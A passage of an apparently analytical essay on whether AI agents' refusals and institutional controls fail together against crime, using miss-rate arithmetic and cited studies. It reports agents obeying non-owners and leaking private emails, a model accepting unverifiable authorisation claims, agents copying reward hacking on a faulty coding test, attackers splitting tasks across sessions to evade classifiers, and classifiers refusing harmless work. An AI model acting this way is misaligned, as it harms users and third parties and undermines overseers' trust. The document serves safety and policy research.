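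In other cases, a separate system refuses instead of the agent. Anthropic screens requests to its Fable models with classifiers, and a weaker model answers whatever they block. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said this affected under 5 percent of sessions on average and acknowledged that some of the blocked requests were harmless. The effect was more noticeable in outside tests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* says the weaker model took over on about 8 percent of one company's test tasks, mostly science questions. Another company reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

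Safeguards can block harmless work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a test of command-line work because its cybersecurity safeguards interrupted unrelated tasks. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, according to Anthropic. Most wrongful refusals with this model therefore probably come from the classifiers.

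Agents can also defer too much to rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that language models refuse to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A tenant trying to get round an unlawful lease clause might get no more help than a landlord trying to get round the law.

### What agents know and what institutions know

An agent receives the order before anything has happened, which banks and police normally don't. An agent working inside a company may also read messages and accounts that a regulator wouldn't obtain for years. But an agent usually has to take the principal's word for who they are and why they want the work done.

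Agents are often poor at questioning orders or the people who give them. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who didn't own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents did most of what these strangers asked, including handing over 124 email records, and refused only requests that looked openly suspicious. One agent grew suspicious and refused to arrange a meeting with someone, but gave away that person's private email address in the process.

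Mythos 5.1 was also somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. An AI company could verify some of these claims, for example by asking a customer for its contract to test a client's network. That takes time, but the company can do it once per customer instead of once per request.

The company can also connect requests that an agent handles separately. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a fraudster, and fraudsters are ten times as likely as honest customers to ask for a certain kind of letter. Only about one in 1,000 accounts that ask for the letter is fraudulent, so an agent that refused them all would turn away about 999 honest customers for each fraudster it stopped. But if the company finds four independent clues of that strength in the same account, the account is about as likely to be fraudulent as honest. The company then has good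 reason to investigate, even though the agent was right to write each letter.

An agent that runs a whole crime would have all four clues too. Kendall's extortionists gave one agent the entire job, so it had every reason to refuse. If they had split the job to avoid a refusal, they would have had to plan the steps and combine the results themselves. That takes time and some skill, and it removes part of the reason for using an agent.

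Institutions can also be deceived. According to Anthropic, the company behind the fake dating apps built in a control that activated only while Apple or Google was reviewing an app. The company could also hide the part that sent payments to outside processors. The reviewers had the authority to reject the apps, but the company could show them a harmless version. User complaints and payment records are harder to fake than an app under review, but they don't exist until the scam is under way.

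### Five crimes compared

The table shows which control is likely to act first against each of five crimes. "E" marks an entry based at least partly on a test or documented case, and "A" marks one based on argument alone.

| Crime | What acts first | What it has to know | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off threat by a first-time offender | Refusal (E) | What the order says (A) | None (A) |
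| Fraud split into harmless-looking tasks | Monitoring by the AI company (E) | That the tasks belong together (E) | Part of the fraud is complete (E) |
| Payment scam with many victims | Monitoring by the AI company or a bank (E) | That many conversations or payments follow a pattern (E) | The first victims have lost money (E) |
| Irreversible physical attack | Refusal, if the order reveals the plan (A) | What the work is for (E) | None (A) |
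| Tax or accounting fraud in a reputable firm | Refusal, if the agent has the real figures (E) | The figures and the relevant law (A) | None (A) |

Suppose a man with no criminal record tells an agent to email his former partner and threaten to publish intimate pictures of her. The order describes the crime, so the agent could recognize and refuse it. He would pass an identity check, and there may be no payment for a bank to stop. The AI company's investigators might find the request afterwards, but by then she would have read the threat. The evidence that an agent would refuse is indirect, because the tests cover malicious tasks in general and not threats of this kind.

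A refusal doesn't stop him from typing the email himself, and none of these tests measured how many people give up. The dice experiments offer some hope, because people were much more honest when they had to say exactly what they wanted. Sonnet 5 is quicker than its predecessor to raise concerns about a request's purpose, and may ask about it before starting work. A man who is asked must either admit what he is doing or lie, which might deter him if he is acting on impulse.

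When a fraud is split among several agents, each one sees much less evidence of it. A fraudster could ask one agent to list a builder's customers, another to copy the layout of an invoice, and a third to write a polite letter announcing new bank details. A bookkeeper might make any of these requests for legitimate reasons.

Anthropic investigated a buyer at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to find Chinese and Hong Kong middlemen for European goods that Russia couldn't buy directly, and to write emails that concealed the real customers. Anthropic describes each request for a quote or a supplier as mundane on its own. By the time Anthropic banned the account, the buyer had already asked Claude to change the recipient on an order described as shipped.

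Refusal might still have worked in that case. The buyer also had Claude write briefings for a director, and these openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. Anyone who read them would have known what the purchases were for. Criminals also have to report to their superiors, and a request to write such a report can reveal a crime that had been split into separate tasks to hide it.

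A scam with many victims leaves a pattern even if every conversation looks normal, as in the dating-app case. A bank can look for a similar pattern in payments. Suppose it freezes an account after five complaints, and one victim in ten complains promptly. About 50 people will have paid before the freeze. If the scam would otherwise have reached 1,000 people, the freeze spares 950 of them. An agent that recognised the scam in the first conversation could have spared all 1,000.

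The case for refusal is strongest when the order is plain and the harm can't be undone, as with President Palmer's order to kill Senator Stephens. Most real attackers would be less open with an agent. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, because the group hid the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude to work out why. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that didn't need Claude. There is no evidence that it fielded a working weapon, but the case shows how far a group can get with an agent that has the technical knowledge to help but can't tell who will use the weapon. Controls on physical parts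 might stop such a group later, as a chemical supplier might stop a poisoner.

Identity checks and payment monitoring reveal little about tax fraud inside a respectable firm. Unlike a scammer, the company is who it claims to be, it pays its bills, and its requests resemble any other firm's accounting requests. But an agent that keeps the books may be able to see the true income when a finance director tells it to declare less. A tax inspector might not discover the difference for years, if at all.

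Current evidence gives little reason to be confident that the agent would object. The older models in the tax game obeyed most orders to declare nothing, and the purchasing assistants gave in to managers. The agent would also have to work out which rules apply. Kolt and colleagues list several possibilities, including the law where the agent operates, where its servers are, or where its developer or user is based. A multinational company could choose whichever lowers its tax bill. It could also give the agent false receipts, and an auditor who phones the supplier would then learn more than the agent could.

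The finance director might tell the agent to lower the tax bill without ordering a crime, much as Wells Fargo's leaders set sales targets. A regulator can at least ask the firm to explain a suspiciously low tax bill, whoever decided how to lower it.

### When the order is clear and when it isn't

Refusal therefore works best against crimes that an agent can recognise from its instructions and the material it is given. It adds the most protection when outsiders would struggle to detect the crime, as with false accounts, or couldn't reverse it, as with a killing. Institutions are better at catching crimes that become visible only when somebody compares many tasks, customers or payments, and crimes in which the principal tells the agent a convincing lie that an outsider can check.

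These two rules conflict when the harm would be irreversible but the preparation looks innocent. An agent may not recognise the danger, and waiting for a pattern of victims would be disastrous. Biology has the clearest examples, because the same experiment can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic found that one researcher was using Claude to redesign toxins, mostly for medical purposes, and had told it to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic's classifier was built to stop novices from making known weapons, so it let most of this work through by design.

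Anthropic concluded from such cases that it can't reliably infer a scientist's intent from highly technical requests, and that only trusted users should get its most capable biological tools. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations with beneficial uses in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for the less restricted Mythos version. An institution can therefore act before the agent starts work, using information about the customer that the agent wouldn't have.

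Even that check can fail when the applicant is honest. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science. They could have misinformed an agent or an identity checker about the purpose of their work without lying.

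## Do refusal and institutional controls fail independently?

Refusal and institutional controls probably don't fail independently. A criminal persistent enough to get past an agent's refusals may well get past an identity check too, so the two together are likely to stop fewer crimes than their separate records suggest, though they should still stop more than either would alone. Nobody has measured how much their failures overlap for crimes committed with AI agents, but engineers have studied a similar problem in software for 40 years.

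### When can you multiply two miss rates?

Safety engineers usually combine several safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail, an approach called defence in depth. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up.

The benefit of combining refusal with institutional controls depends heavily on how often they fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together once in 10 billion times. If they always fail on the same occasions, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

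Two safeguards fail independently if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. Only in that case can we multiply their miss rates to get the probability that both will miss an attempt. Suppose that casual offenders make 90 percent of criminal attempts and determined offenders make the rest.

| Offenders | Share of attempts | Refusal misses | Institutions miss | Both miss |
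|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 90% | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Determined | 10% | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| All | 100% | 18% | 27% | 9.9% |

Of every 1,000 attempts, 99 succeed, 81 of them by determined offenders. This 9.9 percent success rate is about twice the 4.9 percent found by multiplying the two layers' overall miss rates, 18 percent and 27 percent. Within each group the layers fail independently. Their failures are correlated overall only because the same people are hard for both layers to stop.

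The figures are invented, but persistence does seem to work against both layers. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers given ten tries could bypass the safeguards of models released up to mid-2025 about half the time. In the shell-company experiments described earlier, a customer needed about ten approaches to be offered an untraceable company. A single attempt would usually have failed against either layer.

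Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give a general formula for two layers of defence against attackers. Let r be the chance that refusal misses a particular attempt and i the chance that institutions miss it. Both vary from one attempt to the next, with averages R and I. Then:

chance that both miss = R × I + cov(r, i)

The last term is the covariance, the average of (r − R) × (i − I) over all attempts. It is positive when the attempts that get past refusal also tend to get past institutions. In the example it is 5.04 percentage points, and adding the 4.86 points from R × I gives 9.9 percent. The formula assumes that for any single attempt, the failure of one layer doesn't change the chance that the other fails.

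The covariance can also be negative, which is better than independence. Suppose half of all attempts are plain threats, of which refusal misses 10 percent and institutions miss 80 percent. The other half are frauds split into innocent-looking tasks, of which refusal misses 80 percent and institutions miss 10 percent. Each layer misses 45 percent of attempts overall. Multiplying those rates gives an expected success rate of about 20 percent, but only 8 percent of attempts succeed.

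Refusal and institutional controls probably tend to miss different kinds of crime, which makes the covariance between their failures smaller, but the same skilled and patient people probably get past both, which makes it larger. Nobody knows which effect is stronger.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend making each layer especially strong against whatever tends to get through the others. In the example with casual and determined offenders, if refusal missed half as many casual offenders, its overall miss rate would fall from 18 to 13.5 percent, but 9 percent of all attempts would still succeed. If institutions instead cut their miss rate for determined offenders from 90 to 50 percent, their overall miss rate would fall slightly less, from 27 to 23 percent, but only 6.3 percent of all attempts would succeed.

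### What engineers learned from software

Some engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each answer. These engineers assumed in their calculations that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student separately wrote a program that used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile.

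The researchers then ran every program on the same million test cases. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened only about 126 times if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

The students had made similar mistakes in the same difficult places. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these cases. Programs from both universities shared faults, and so did the program by the student most experienced with this kind of software.

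Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small problem and might not apply to others. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that groups of three of these programs, deciding by vote, were still about ten times as reliable on average as a single program. But some groups of three were worse than some single programs, so the average doesn't guarantee that a particular combination is safe.

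Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs written separately don't fail independently. For each input, they considered the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both programs fail on that input is the square of this proportion. Averaged over all inputs, the chance equals the square of the average proportion, which is what independence would predict, plus the variance in the proportion from input to input. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice the programs will fail together more often than independence predicts.

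The effect can be very large. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, a typical program fails about once in 170 uses. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 30,000 uses. But nearly all the failures come from a few hard cases, so the two fail together once in 270 uses, and the second program hardly helps.

Determined offenders are hard for both refusal and institutional controls to stop. Criminals, unlike radar signals, also look for the cases that controls handle badly. Littlewood and Strigini note that once intruders discover a hole, they may exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it. If determined offenders made 20 percent of attempts instead of 10, both layers in the example would miss 17.8 percent of all attempts, even though neither had become worse at stopping either group.

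But a language model and a bank's payment check differ much more than two students' programs do. Eckhardt and Lee's model draws every program from the same pool, so it can't produce a negative covariance. Littlewood and Strigini describe a later model in which developers deliberately use different methods, and the covariance can be negative.

### Shared failures among AI safeguards

Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven conditions under which they might fail. Three of the easiest to use share nearly all their weaknesses: training a model on human ratings, training it on ratings from another AI system, and having a weaker AI system supervise a stronger one. All three might fail, for example, if a model learned to feign good behaviour during training. A company that adds another technique of the same kind therefore might not make refusals much more reliable.

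This argument is based on how the techniques work, not on measurement. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring and governance, so they don't estimate how often refusal and an outside control would fail together. They do consider such controls promising additions because the controls are so different from training.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured joint failures directly, using 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which should be blocked. The safeguards were a set of 174 fixed rules that checked an action's text for suspicious patterns, and four language models acting as judges.

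Two of the judges each missed 10.5 percent of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, 1.1 percent of the actions would have gotten past both judges, but 5.2 percent did. The fixed rules missed 13.4 percent. Only 1.3 percent got past both the rules and one of those judges, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their errors were independent. Using judges from different companies helped little.

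Yang converts these results into the number of independent layers that would have done equally well. Any two judges were equivalent to only about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers under the stricter count of misses, while a judge plus the fixed rules was equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1. In the example with casual and determined offenders, refusal and institutions together are equivalent to about 1.5 independent layers.

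Improving one safeguard didn't always improve the combination. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rule set's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but the extra rules caught nothing that three judges working together had missed.

Nobody was trying to evade these safeguards, yet the rules still missed 53 percent of a set of unfamiliar cases. A criminal who knew the rules could have written an action that matched none of them. Yang also found too few joint failures to establish that the rules and the judges were independent. Still, the results suggest that an AI company might gain more by adding a fixed limit, such as a cap on how much money an agent can send, than by having another language model check the first one's work.

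### What could defeat both layers at once?

A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that defeats several safeguards together. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a system, two of which were spares. Refusal and institutional controls share at least four such weaknesses.

An AI company may train its model to refuse illegal orders, check customers' identities, watch for misuse and ban accounts. All four controls can get worse together if managers cut the safety budget or staff never think of a particular crime. An exchange's hold on a suspicious payment would be unaffected, because a different company runs the exchange.

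**A government can put pressure on all of these controls.** A president who wanted to protect an illegal operation could threaten the developer of an agent that refused orders, a bank with the loss of its licence, and a prosecutor with dismissal. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that a government may punish a supplier for imposing limits, though the courts have so far disagreed about how much of the punishment was legal. A second company doesn't add much protection if the same official can intimidate both.

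**Open weights let users remove several controls at once.** A gang that runs its own copy of a model escapes the AI company's checks and can train away the refusals. Dangerous skills removed before release may also be restored. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed such a removal. Payment controls and the police remain, so they are less likely than the company's checks to fail when refusal does.

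**Copies of one model can make the same mistakes.** A bank is separate from the gang's agent, but its judgement may not be independent if its fraud screening runs on the same model. A false story that fools the agent could also fool the screening.

Buying a model from a different company might not help much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found a similar result for programs written by AI, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026). Letting five programs vote gave less than half the improvement expected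 if their errors were independent.

These studies tested knowledge and programming, not willingness to commit crimes. But police and banks will increasingly use AI to catch criminals who use AI, as Shah suggested in 2020, and they may then have some of the same blind spots.

### When agents copy one another's cheating

Agents that work together can also weaken one another's restraint. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents had to write code, but one of the tests was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could submit honest work, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

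Of the agents running the model that Vaid tested most, 7 percent cheated when working alone, and 94 percent cheated when they could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Suppose a fraud needs four such agents to break a rule. If each had an independent 7 percent chance of doing so, all four would break it about once in 42,000 cases. If they could see one another's work, the chance that at least one would break the rule unprompted is about 25 percent. If each of the other three then had a 94 percent chance of following, all four would break it in about 21 percent of cases.

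Catching the cheating didn't reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. The shared record nearly always marked the cheats as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw one there still went on to cheat. So if a bank or auditor approves an illegal transaction and other agents can read the approval, those agents may become less likely to refuse illegal orders.

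Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning about the faulty test cut this to 12, and a second to 2. Warnings helped much less once the system had accepted a cheat. Replacing the agents may also help, because a fresh agent that took over with only written notes from one that had seen an accepted cheat was hardly more likely than usual to cheat on a new problem.

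Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and an agent that cheats on a coding test might still refuse to threaten Kendall. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But a company can't assume that 100 agents give it 100 independent chances of a refusal.

### Refusals as warnings

A refusal can help institutions catch the offender who made the request, if the AI company keeps a record and somebody looks at it. Anthropic's investigation of the platform for virologists began with one blocked request.

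Persistence would help the determined offenders get past refusal, but it would also make them easier to notice. If an agent refused each of them eight times before they found wording that worked, and each refusal had an independent 10 percent chance of leading to a lasting ban, about 57 percent would lose their access before they succeeded. The share of all attempts that get past both layers would fall from 9.9 to 5.3 percent, almost as low as multiplication predicted.

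A refusal is a less useful warning because honest customers often get refusals too. A company that investigated every refusal would waste most of its time, and one that banned people automatically would punish security researchers and novelists. A company could instead look for accounts that keep rewording the same request. A gang could respond by making each attempt with a different company, which would leave one refusal in each company's records. The pattern would then be visible only if the companies shared their records. If the gang ran its own model, no company would have a record of the attempts.

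Bans in turn make refusal more effective, because they limit how many times a criminal can try. In an earlier example, each agent had a 5 percent chance of complying, and 20 attempts gave a gang about a 64 percent chance of success. If a ban stopped the gang after three attempts, its chance would be about 14 percent.

Refusal also causes delay, though this matters only if somebody uses the time. A week's delay may let a software company repair a flaw before a hacker can exploit it. It won't help Kendall if nobody knows the gang has chosen him, but investigators already following the gang might close its accounts before it reaches him. In these cases refusal and institutions are complements, meaning each is more useful when the other is present.

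### Trading refusal for an identity check

An AI company can also weaken one layer because it trusts the other. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI gives verified security researchers access to capabilities that it restricts for ordinary accounts. For those researchers, the identity check partly replaces refusal.

Suppose 1,000 criminals want code for a cyberattack, and the ordinary model complies with 10 percent of them, so 100 succeed. The company then offers verified users a model that complies with 80 percent of such requests. If 50 of the criminals (5 percent) pass the verification check, 40 of them get the code. The other 950 use the ordinary model and 95 of them succeed, making 135 in all. If only 1 percent passed, the total would be 107.

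Under these assumptions, verified access always helps some criminals, so the case for it depends on how much it helps defenders. A company could offset the extra risk by monitoring verified accounts more closely. It could also restore the stronger refusals when it has less reason to trust an account, as OpenAI does for individual members without a hardware passkey.

This trade violates the independence assumption behind Littlewood and Strigini's formula, because a criminal who fools the identity check also makes refusal more likely to fail. An insider, like the two cybersecurity professionals who pleaded guilty to conspiring to extort companies, might not need to fool the check.

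### How could researchers measure the overlap?

Testing each layer separately can't reveal the covariance between their failures. Researchers would have to put the same attempts through both layers and count how many got past only the agent, only the bank, both or neither. Ordinary records can't supply this count, because an attempt that an agent refuses never reaches the bank, so nobody learns whether the bank would have stopped it.

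Testers could instead stage crimes against invented victims, with the consent of an AI company and a cryptocurrency exchange. They would give each order to an ordinary agent to see whether it refused, then repeat the crime with an agent that obeyed to see whether anyone else stopped it. They should vary the type of crime and the number of times they reword a refused order, since one probably raises the covariance and the other lowers it. In some trials they should keep both refusal and institutional controls in place and continue trying after a refusal, as a real gang would, to measure the value of refusals as warnings.

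About 400 staged attempts would be enough to distinguish a joint miss rate of 9.9 percent from one of 4.9 percent. Applying the result to real crime would be harder, because researchers would also need to know how many determined offenders there are. Police could estimate this from solved cases by checking how often each suspect had reworded a request or opened a new account, though these cases would leave out the most careful offenders.

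The researchers should decide in advance what counts as a miss. One of Yang's judges often referred dangerous actions to a human instead of blocking them. Its miss rate was 1.4 percent if a referral counted as catching the action and 9.8 percent if it didn't, and switching between these definitions reversed five of the study's conclusions. The same question would arise in staged crimes if an exchange held a payment for an hour and then released it.

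No single organisation could run the whole test, because the AI company sees the refusals and the exchange sees the payments. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. A regulator might therefore have to require companies to take part and combine their results.

Experiments can't show whether refusal and institutional controls fail independently for very rare and very serious crimes, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures have to be extremely rare, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. To be 95 percent confident that refusal and institutions together miss fewer than one attempt in 100,000, testers would have to stage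 about 300,000 attempts and have at least one of the two safeguards stop every attempt. For such crimes, governments will have to choose safeguards that they have good reason to think have different weaknesses, such as an agent that refuses to design a pathogen and a supplier that refuses to make its DNA.
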